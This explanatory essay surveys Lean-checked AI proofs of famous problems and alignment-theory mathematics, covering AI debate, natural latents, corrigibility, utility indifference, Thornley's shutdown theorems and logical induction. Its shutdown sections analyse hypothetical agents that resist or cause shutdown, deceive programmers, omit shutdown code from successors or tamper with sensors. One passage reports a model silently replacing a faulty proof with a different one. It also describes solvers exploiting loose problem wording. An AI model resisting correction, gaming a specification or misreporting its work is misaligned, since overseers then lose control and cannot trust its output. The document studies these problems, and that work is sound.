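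| The code does not run | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The proof assumes something extra | Lean listed only the three standard axioms |
| Somebody has altered a definition in the library | Sutherland compared the Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte |
| The code proves some other theorem | Two programs compared it with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement |
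| The kernel has a bug | Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, went through the exported proof |

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the library had 175,187 modules and that one of the independent kernels checked the whole export in under 28 minutes. Claude contributed to both the proof and Sutherland's checks, but nobody has to take its word for the result, because the checking programs are ordinary software that anyone with a large enough computer can rerun.

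Alpöge also played no part in wording the theorem in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, as part of a project to expand the library's number theory, and they had no reason to make it easy for him.

Experts have barely started reading the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. Even Alpöge does not fully understand it, and he wrote in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out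 might make no sense.

### Why Epoch AI avoided Lean

In its FAQ, Epoch AI gives three reasons for not using Lean to check its open problems, and adds that none of them is an objection to other people's Lean-based tests.

Some problems are hard to state in Lean today because a statement can only use formally defined terms, and many areas of mathematics still lack some of the definitions they need. Epoch did not want to leave those areas out.

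Epoch also wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalization, particularly because nobody can predict how much work it will take to formalize an unknown solution. This reason has weakened quickly. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes formal proofs as "excruciatingly tedious" to produce until very recently. OpenAI's systems then formalized a major result in 17 hours. A laboratory with thousands of agents can evidently treat formalization as a finishing step, though a small team with an ordinary budget may still find it the hardest part.

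Lean is still maturing as a programming platform and may contain obscure bugs that an AI system could exploit. A bug in the kernel, the part that checks proofs, might let it accept a false theorem. The usual defense is to use separately written checkers as well. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

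Some people expect that defense to fail at least once. The forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that experienced Lean users discuss for at least 48 hours before anyone finds it flawed. The proof must also pass Comparator, one of the two programs that matched the Riemann statement. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

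### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A *faithful statement* is a formal statement that has the intended meaning of the informal problem. Small conventions can make a statement unfaithful. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2, ...) from another must give a natural number, so Lean gives 0 when the true result would be negative. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0.

Suppose somebody formalizes Fermat's last theorem, which says that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. On paper, the equation is equivalent to *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ − *z*ⁿ = 0. If the formalizer uses that version with natural numbers, Lean will accept the counterexample *x* = 1, *y* = 1, *z* = 2 and *n* = 3. The left side is 1 + 1 − 8, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the equation holds. The formalizer then has a valid proof from the standard axioms that the formal statement is false,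 even though Andrew Wiles proved the theorem itself in the 1990s.

The kernel is correct here, because the formal statement is false. Writing the equation without subtraction fixes the statement, and so does using integers, which include negative numbers. A person can easily spot the problem when it is in one line, but less easily when the subtraction is in a definition three files away.

A more serious case came up in January 2026 on Lean Zulip (2026), a chat forum for Lean users. Somebody had claimed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and said it used a formal statement from a public collection of Millennium problems. Tomas Skrivan thought the statement was wrong, partly because it gave each solution a time *T* that was a real number. If *T* is how long the solution lasts, the statement requires only a smooth flow up to some finite time. Mathematicians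 have long known that a smooth flow exists for a short while, and the prize problem is whether it continues forever.

Some users of Lean Zulip suggested publishing "challenge files", which contain a theorem's statement and import nothing outside Mathlib. Comparator can then test whether a submitted proof has the same statement, which stops a solver from quietly changing the theorem. The challenge file can still state the theorem incorrectly, so it helps to write it and have experts read it before anyone has a proof to defend.

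Projects can also limit what they claim. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, from uda-lab, proves that the Navier–Stokes equations have solutions in a generalized sense. A careless reader might mistake this for a solution to the prize problem, and the project's description states that it does not claim these solutions are smooth.

### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand open problems in papers, letters and talks. Thomas Bloom, a member of Epoch's editorial board, collects them on a website, and they have become a popular test for AI systems. Erdős often posed a problem from memory, wording it slightly differently each time, so the recorded version sometimes lacks a condition he would have taken for granted.

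Problem 124, for example, starts with a few bases *d* for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of powers of these bases, using no power of the same base twice. In the hard version, which Erdős published with three colleagues in 1996, the small powers can't be used. Elsewhere he left that condition out.

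If the zeroth power of each base is allowed, the problem has a short solution. Suppose all the available powers are listed in increasing order. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. If a list starts with 1, and no number on it exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from the list. To check the second condition, let *a* be the next number on the list. For each base *d*, the first power not yet listed is at least *a*, so the powers already listed add up to at least (*a* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least *a* − 1, and the condition holds. If the solver has to start from higher powers, the list no longer begins with 1 and this argument does not apply.

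In late 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, which proved the easy version in Lean within hours. Early reports announced that AI had solved an Erdős problem. The proof was correct and matched a question Erdős had published, but the harder version that mathematicians had cared about was still open. Bloom's website now treats the two as separate questions.

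Problem 728 had a wider loophole. It asks for infinitely many triples of numbers for which *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by a certain margin (*n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). Taken literally, the problem is trivial, because setting *a* = *n* makes both products equal to *n*! × *b*!, so one divides the other. Contributors to the website concluded that Erdős must have meant *a* and *b* to stay well below *n*, and in January 2026 Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to obtain a Lean proof of that version. TechSpot reports that some mathematicians said the result resembled earlier human work and doubted whether the approach was new.

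Researchers at Google DeepMind measured how common such slips are by running a system based on the Gemini model on 700 problems that the website listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts graded 200 candidate answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those solved the problem as intended. The other 50 depended on a reading that no mathematician would find interesting. A solver that searches hard for any answer that fits a problem's wording will find the gaps in that wording. Formal proof does not cause this, since the answers were in ordinary mathematical prose.

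A faithfully stated problem may also have been solved already, which Lean cannot detect by checking a proof. According to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, Erdős problem 707 was resolved in October 2025 with a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, meaning that a person got the code by describing to an AI model what it should do. The two mathematicians responsible then found that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős asked the question.

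Bloom's website handles these cases mostly by discussion. Each problem has a comment thread, and when somebody finds a loophole, Bloom can reword the problem and record what happened to the original. The site separately marks results that have a Lean proof, and many entries link to a formal statement in Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind started. Its maintainers correct formal statements that don't match the intended problem, and a suspiciously easy proof is a common sign of a mismatch. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, which asks AI systems for formal proofs, also needs accurate statements, because a loose one would let a model score without solving the intended problem.

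### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep doing so or its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found a proof after 88 hours that the speed can grow without bound. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version of the proof.

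The official description lists four statements, labeled A to D, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Under A and B, smooth motion always continues without an outside force. Under C and D, it can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's model proved C and D. In its solution the fluid begins at rest, and the force drives a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up.

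This meets the official criterion. It leaves open whether a fluid can break down when nothing pushes it, a possibility that A and B rule out. Many would have thought this the more natural question. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, still seemed to consider the matter closed. He told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that he was thrilled the problem was solved, and gave much of the credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method the proof builds on.

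People have found the written version hard to read. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans", but thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

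In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared parts of the paper with parts of the Lean code and showed that the two don't contain the same proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function in terms of those of another, using four extra derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. The Lean code also has a different bound for a later pressure estimate, proved by a different method.

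Bastounis and colleagues use a much smaller example to explain how this happens. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The theorem, which is true, says that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 this product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the code has a strong incentive to repair or replace a faulty argument, and a successful check doesn't show whether it has done so.

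Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code supports the theorem, and they argue that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other, without claiming that it is wrong. That seems right, and it matters because later mathematicians are likely to borrow lemmas from the paper rather than from the code. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether programs halt. This rules out a general procedure for faithful translation, but experts can still compare one paper with one Lean file. Large formalization projects make this comparison easier with what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a blueprint, a map of every formal statement in the proof and its dependencies on the others.

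OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize, but Clay's rules do not require anyone to submit a claim. The paper would have to appear in a qualifying journal, and two years would then have to pass, so an award cannot come before the autumn of 2028 unless the institute changes its rules.

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a 79-page paper on the unforced question, claiming that a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that, according to the paper's repository, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the team has yet to release. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

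Most of OpenAI's later results are at an even earlier stage. In October it published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many have Lean proofs. OpenAI said that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians are the only check on those.

### A bounty in alignment theory

A few questions in alignment theory are precise enough for a proof or a counterexample to settle them. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two minds that model the world differently must nevertheless share some of their concepts. In April 2025 they offered $500 for an answer to one of the mathematical questions this raises, in *Are (Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents All You Need?*

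Suppose two letters, *X*₁ and *X*₂, both mention the same secret word, and each adds gossip of its own that has nothing to do with the other's. The word explains everything the letters have in common, and a reader can learn it from either one. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable Λ with these properties a *natural latent*. They state the properties using *I*(*A*;*B*|*C*), the amount that *A* reveals about *B* to someone who already knows *C*:

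- *I*(*X*₁;*X*₂|Λ) is at most ε, so once Λ is known, one letter reveals almost nothing about the other.
- *I*(Λ;*X*₁|*X*₂) and *I*(Λ;*X*₂|*X*₁) are at most ε, so each letter alone reveals almost everything about Λ that the two reveal together.

The secret word meets these conditions with ε = 0. So does the secret word combined with the roll of an unrelated die. Neither letter reveals anything about the die, so the second letter adds nothing to what the first reveals. But a variable that is partly a die roll is a poor candidate for a shared concept. A *deterministic* natural latent rules this out by requiring that either letter alone almost fixes the value of Λ. In this example, the solver can drop the die and keep the secret word. The conjecture was that whenever an approximate natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors of comparable size.

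A proof would have to give a bound on the new errors that works for every pair of variables. A counterexample would be a sequence of cases in which ε shrinks much faster than the best deterministic error. Either would settle the question, and a mathematician could check it without having any view about AI.

In August 2025, four months after offering the bounty, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof. They had also published a related result about replacing a latent with a freshly drawn copy. That October they reported that two other researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, had shown them that the related result was wrong. They published a replacement that measures the errors with a different quantity. The error had stood for less than two months, and its discovery did not lead to an argument over who was right. Whether trained AI systems contain natural latents is a separate,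 experimental question.

### Two kinds of theorem about debate

In 2026 a contributor to an alignment forum published a project that tried to reduce each open problem in the field to a statement that is either true or false. An AI model wrote most of the Lean code. Several of the project's theorems concern AI debate, in which two systems argue over a question to help a human judge reach a better answer than the judge would alone.

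One theorem is that, for claims built from simple claims with "and", "or" and "not", the side that is right wins the debate if the judge scores the simple claims correctly. Another is that a single error by the judge can make a false claim win. A reader who went through the code objected that a judge who can score every simple claim can work out the whole claim without any debaters, and that the proof about errors consists of one example in which both the judge and the verdict are wrong. A third theorem had a name suggesting that debate can pick out the truth even while the means of correcting the judge has broken down, but the reader found that it consisted of inequalities between whole numbers, with variables named after parts of a debate.

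The author largely agreed, and conceded that the third name was misleading. Lean's check of a proof does not depend on the names used in it. The project also declared its main claims about alignment as axioms, which the author described as hypotheses still to be checked. Listing the axioms reveals such assumptions immediately, but only a reader who knows the subject will notice that a theorem is trivial.

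*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proves a much more substantial result, which addresses a known weakness in earlier debate protocols. In those protocols, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller ones so that at least one must be false, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. The honest opponent knows that the argument is bad but can't point to the flaw.

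In the new protocol, one system, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover may then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, which moves the debate to that smaller claim. This repeats until the debate reaches a claim that the judge can check directly. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the flaw. Under the theorem's conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

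Because of those conditions, the theorem does not yet provide a working method. The judge has to be right about the small claims at the end. The theorem also describes what good strategies can achieve, and training may fail to find them. The most restrictive condition is that the honest side's argument be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change its conclusion. An argument with a hundred independent steps, all of them necessary, is not stable. If every step is certain but the estimator gives each one a probability of 99 percent, the probability of the conclusion drops to about 37 percent. Nobody has shown how many of the questions people would want to put to a debate have stable arguments.

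## Lists of requirements

Researchers can start from a protocol and work out when it succeeds, as in the theorem about prover-estimator debate. They can also start from an informal idea, such as a machine that lets people correct it, list several things any such machine would have to do, and ask for one construction that does them all.

A researcher can settle the problem as stated by finding a construction and proving that it meets every condition, or by proving that nothing can, as Kenneth Arrow did in 1951 for a short list of conditions on fair voting. Other people can check either proof. The attempts can also reveal that the list was wrong, because it admits something nobody wanted or leaves out something everybody had assumed. No theorem can establish that a list fails to capture an idea. Only people who know the list's purpose can judge that, just as only people who know what a problem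 was meant to ask can judge whether a formal statement is faithful to it.

### The shutdown problem

An AI system is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, for example by changing its goals or switching it off. Almost any goal gives a system a reason not to cooperate, because the system will usually achieve less of that goal once it is off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. A capable system would then also try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

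Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the idea to a single shutdown button. Their agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events, and it chooses the action with the highest expected number. First the agent acts. Then the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which. Finally the agent acts again. The programmers already have two utility functions: *U*ₙ describes the agent's normal goal and may contain mistakes, while *U*ₛ rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one function *U* that meets five requirements:

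1. *U* gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. *U* gives the agent no reason to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. *U* gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause somebody else to press it.
4. *U* gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes *U*ₙ.

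Soares and colleagues presented these as minimum requirements for a solution, and admitted that they were not yet sure what corrigible behavior involves. They wanted a model small enough to analyze in which an agent would still have reasons to deceive or resist its programmers, and did not expect anyone to fit such a button to a real machine.

The simplest way to combine the functions is to use *U*ₙ if the button stays unpressed and otherwise give a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose the agent expects 100 from continuing its work, the button has a one-half chance of being pressed, and shutting down gives 20. Leaving the button alone is then worth 60 on average. If the agent loses only 10 by disabling the button, disabling it is worth 90, so the agent does that and breaks requirement 2. With a shutdown reward of 200, the agent does best by getting somebody to press the button, which breaks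 requirement 3. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that the programmers press it.

### Paying the agent for what it loses

Armstrong's idea was to make the agent indifferent to the button by compensating it exactly. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, *a* is the agent's first action, and:

- *U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button
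- *U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody does
- *f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | unpressed; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed; *a*]

E stands for the expected value, given what follows the bar. The first term of *f* is the utility the agent could have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. With the numbers above, *f* is 100 − 20 = 80, so shutting down brings 20 + 80 = 100, the same as carrying on. Disabling the button would now lower the agent's expected utility by 10, from 100 to 90, so the agent does not disable it. If somebody presses the button, the agent's final action cannot change *f*, so the agent does what *U*ₛ rewards and shuts down, which satisfies requirement 1.

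Requirements 2 and 3 seem to hold as well, but Soares and colleagues found an exception. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. When the button is pressed, the formula compensates the agent with the amount it would expect if the button stayed unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so that amount is 10. The agent now gets 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm and arranges its own shutdown after tails, which breaks requirement 3. If an arm that pressed the button after heads already existed, the agent would remove it, which breaks requirement 2.

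Requirement 4 fails completely. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the shutdown code would raise *U*ₙ from 100 to 101. If somebody then presses the button, the machinery keeps running and *U*ₛ falls from 20 to −1,000. But *f* rises to 101 + 1,000 = 1,101, so the agent still gets 101. To gain one point, the agent would leave out the code however disastrous a failed shutdown was.

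The agent meets requirement 5, but in a way its designers would not welcome. Until it sees whether somebody has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes *U*ₙ and is certain nobody will press it, so it does not prepare for a shutdown.

The failure over successors also exposed a gap in the list. An agent has to spend some time and effort to keep its successors obedient, and the word "otherwise" in requirement 5 does not specify how much. An agent that does whatever it takes might waste valuable resources checking repeatedly that it can still shut down. Soares and colleagues left this open, along with what "shut down" means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. If it stops all its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes the building apart, some of the machinery must keep running for days. According to *Utility indifference*,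 a later article with the same title as Armstrong's report, the report invented a crisp problem but did not solve it.

### Why the requirements are hard to meet together

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked which properties of an agent cause the problem. Thornley's three requirements are that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The list has no requirement about successors, and the agent no longer has to maximize a utility function. Because agents without utility functions are allowed, Thornley's theorems cover more kinds of agent than the 2015 results, and there are more kinds of agent among which to look for a solution.

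In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. The theorem has six conditions. Among other things, the agent must think one step ahead, favor better chances of what it prefers, have no objection to tampering with the button as such, and have preferences between two options that don't depend on what else is available. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which somebody presses it.

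An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result. The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be so neutral if its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can have a short run or a long one and find from 0 to 5 facts in either. When two runs are equally long, it prefers the one with more facts. Suppose it considers a short run with 3 facts equal to a long run with 2. It must then prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run, and that short run to a long run with 1. The agent can therefore consider each short run equal to at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and at most 6 of these pairs can be equal, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

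Tampering takes time and resources, so the agent might not bother with it. The Third Theorem shows that this is less likely for patient agents. If the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, it would also give up the 50 and spend the first step preventing a shutdown so that it could find the 101 afterwards. A more patient agent will sacrifice more to control the button, and a very impatient agent is of little use.

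These theorems narrow the search for a solution to the shutdown problem but do not prove that none exists. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, its designers must make it break at least one of the conditions. Thornley examines each condition and finds none for which it is clear both that someone could train a useful agent to break it and that doing so would help. Utility indifference breaks the condition that preferences do not depend on the other options available. Thornley was also exploring agents with incomplete preferences. A person who cannot choose between two jobs may still be unable to choose after one employer adds ten dollars to the salary. Similarly, an agent could prefer more facts to fewer within runs of equal length but have no preference between a short run and a long one.

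*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses nearly the same three-part list and, as its title indicates, also favors incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the First Theorem supports the much stronger claim that the difficulty of shutting down AI systems is catastrophic. Establishing that claim would also require showing that real systems meet the theorem's conditions.

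### Claimed constructions

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that stops a utility maximizer from resisting when authorized people change its goals. Holtman proves that the layer works "in a large set of non-hostile universes". The restriction matters because a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) claims to give the first implementable framework for corrigibility with provable guarantees. The paper restates the five requirements of 2015 and begins with the result that no agent maximizing a single stream of reward can meet all five in every environment that has a shutdown action, an action that lets the agent replace its reward with a higher constant, and disasters that the reward function scores as positive.

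Nayebi's own agent adds up five scores: for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task should never outweigh the safety scores. In the basic version, a one-round game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or shut the agent down. Waiting earns the highest deference score, so the best policy always waits. Nayebi proves that this policy meets requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5. However, the agent in this game cannot rewrite its reward, an action that was available in the impossibility result.

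Successors come in only when the game has several rounds, and for that version Nayebi rewrites the list.

| Requirement in 2015 | Thornley | Nayebi, several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down after a press | Kept | Kept; the rules of the game carry out the shutdown |
| Do not prevent a press | Kept | Extended: no action may erode human control more than doing nothing would |
| Do not cause a press | Kept | Kept, as part of the same rule |
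| Build only obedient successors | Left out | Kept; every successor automatically copies the agent's values |
| Otherwise maximize *U*ₙ | Pursue goals competently | Maximize the task score, subject to the other rules |

Nayebi ranks the task last, which addresses the conflict Soares and colleagues left open in 2015 between keeping successors obedient and pursuing the normal goal. But Nayebi also changed the problem in other ways. The 2015 agent works independently until somebody presses a button, while Nayebi's agent submits every action for approval. Soares and colleagues also required a utility function that would give the agent an incentive to build obedient successors, whereas Nayebi's agent cannot build disobedient ones.

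The theorem for several rounds also applies only to extremely impatient agents. It uses a discount factor γ, so a reward one round away counts γ times as much as a reward now. Each of three safety margins must be larger than 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the maximum sum of one round's weighted scores. One of these margins is smaller than the weight on the fourth score, and *M* is more than four times that weight because the three scores above it have larger weights. These conditions require γ to be less than 1/9, so a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1/81 of its value. By the reasoning of Thornley's Third Theorem, such an agent would be of little use.

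Soares and colleagues had already rejected adding penalties for deception or blocking the button, because an agent that can gain by misleading its programmers will look for methods the penalties do not cover. Nayebi's weights make the penalties decisive but do not extend them to new cases. Nayebi acknowledges that somebody must still train accurate measures of deference, truthfulness and the rest, and that an agent may exploit their errors. The 2015 problem may therefore remain open even if all the theorems are correct.

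Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rewritten list. Someone could build an agent that breaks the list only if a given program halts, so a program that judged every agent correctly would solve the halting problem. A check is feasible over a limited number of steps. A list of requirements can therefore be exact enough for a proof about one design without providing a test that works for all agents.

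### Logical induction

Work on *logical uncertainty* also began with a list of requirements, and in this case researchers found a construction that meets most of them. People can be unsure of a fact that already follows from what they know, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. They need more computation to settle it, not more observations of the world. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of doubt, because it requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. If the digit is in fact a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so anyone certain of the sum would also have to be certain of the digit.

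*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) collects 17 properties that earlier writers thought a good reasoner should have. According to the paper, they listed such properties because it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution. The first property is that a computer must be able to carry out the method. The second is that the reasoner's beliefs should be consistent in the limit, as its thinking time goes to infinity. The fourth is that it should use statistical patterns, for example by giving a probability of about 10 percent to a distant digit of π being 7. The eleventh is that it should expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

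A reasoner can satisfy a single property and still be bad. The second property allows a reasoner to assign 100 percent probability to each of two incompatible claims until it can compute the answer. The third therefore requires its probabilities to be roughly consistent before then.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only the first and twelfth properties. The twelfth is that nobody should be able in practice to make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner. They then proved that the second through eleventh properties follow.

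"Logical Induction" calls its exact version of the twelfth property the *logical induction criterion*. The criterion treats each mathematical claim as a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share, and that price is the probability the reasoner gives the claim. Meanwhile a slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, releases more theorems. A *trader* is a rule for deciding what to buy and sell each day, given all the prices so far. A trader is efficient if it works out its trades for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. Each day, a trader's holdings are valued under every way of marking claims true or false that the theorems so far allow. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. Prices meet the criterion if no efficient trader exploits them.

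Suppose the reasoner keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. A proof appears on day *t*, and from then on every share bought for 50 cents is worth a dollar. The trader never risks more than *t*/2 dollars, and its profit grows without limit, so these prices fail the criterion.

A trader can also profit without knowing which claims are true. If a theorem shows that at least one of two claims is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 together and must be worth at least $10.

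The other properties follow because prices that lacked them would give some trader an opportunity of this kind. If the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 5 cents for large *n*, a trader that bought one share each time would win about one time in ten and gain 5 cents per share on average. So the prices must approach 10 cents if no fast method can predict the digits. Prices must also reflect patterns before the proofs are found. If a fast procedure generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* must approach $1 as *n* grows, even if its proof would not appear until much later.

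To construct such prices, Garrabrant and colleagues combine more and more traders into one large trader, and each day choose prices from which it cannot profit. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, if a trader bought shares in the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents" when they were below 50 cents and sold them at 50 or above, no price would be stable. The criterion therefore allows only trading rules that change continuously with the prices, so between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

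No method could have met the whole list, because none can have the thirteenth property as well as the first and second. The thirteenth is that a reasoner that sees more and more instances of a true general claim approaches certainty about the claim. The fourteenth is that people can use the algorithm in practice, and the fifteenth is that it concentrates on the questions relevant to a decision. The algorithm has neither of these properties, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider the last two on the list unclear. They describe its running time as "abysmal". Many of its guarantees cover only what happens eventually, and in general nobody can compute how long that will take. They accept that readers may disagree about whether a property that holds only in the limit counts as met.

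Ten properties follow from one condition, which is better evidence than if the algorithm had been adjusted to meet them separately, because an algorithm fitted to a list can satisfy every item and still miss the idea behind it. Earlier writers had also proposed many of these properties, some decades before. But Garrabrant and colleagues chose which to include, so the score of 12 out of 17 means little by itself.

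### Diamonds and unlimited computing power

Garrabrant and colleagues set running time aside because they wanted to know what good reasoning is before asking how to do it efficiently. Alignment researchers have proposed a benchmark that similarly removes practical limits. The task is to program a computer with unlimited computing power, internet access, an automated factory and a lot of money to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. The researchers thought that anyone who could do this would have completed a large share of alignment research.

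Maximizing diamond is a convenient goal because it does not require settling what people value, and with unlimited computing power, slow hardware cannot explain a failure. The remaining difficulty is knowing what program to write. If the program maximizes the amount of diamond that a sensor reports, it may do best by tampering with the sensor. If it maximizes carbon atoms in a certain arrangement, it needs a way to recognize diamond after it adopts a better theory of physics that does not describe the world in terms of atoms.

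Garrabrant and colleagues defend this kind of idealization with the example of Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. The theory uses every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simple ones, which no computer can do in full. But its basic method of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They also expect engineers to build reliable systems more easily if they can relate their approximations to an ideal method known to behave well. The Solomonoff example would be stronger with evidence that practitioners learned the method from his theory instead of developing it independently.

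The main objection is that solving the idealized problem may not help with real systems. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them, and they understand little of what goes on inside them. Thornley points out that if engineers train an agent not to block its shutdown button, they cannot tell whether it has learned a general aversion to tampering or only learned to avoid the particular tricks they penalized. A flawless diamond program would not help them, because a programmer would have written its goal directly.

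Failure to write a safe program for an unlimited computer would also be weaker evidence than it seems that the task is hopeless on a smaller one, because some of the danger comes from the computer's power. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is easy to shut down because it has no information that people can shut it down and no means of stopping them. An unlimited computer would not have these limitations to make it safe.

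The benchmark is also hard to use as a success criterion because nobody can run a proposed program on the imaginary computer and measure the diamond. A solver would have to prove a theorem about what the program does, after someone had defined "diamond", "reliably" and the environment in which the computer operates. Garrabrant and colleagues had an exact criterion and could prove that their algorithm met it, but the diamond benchmark still lacks the list of requirements that such a proof would need.

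## Surviving every known counterexample

Another alignment problem about a diamond also has no formal statement, but researchers can still test proposed solutions. They keep a method only until someone describes a possible world in which it fails.

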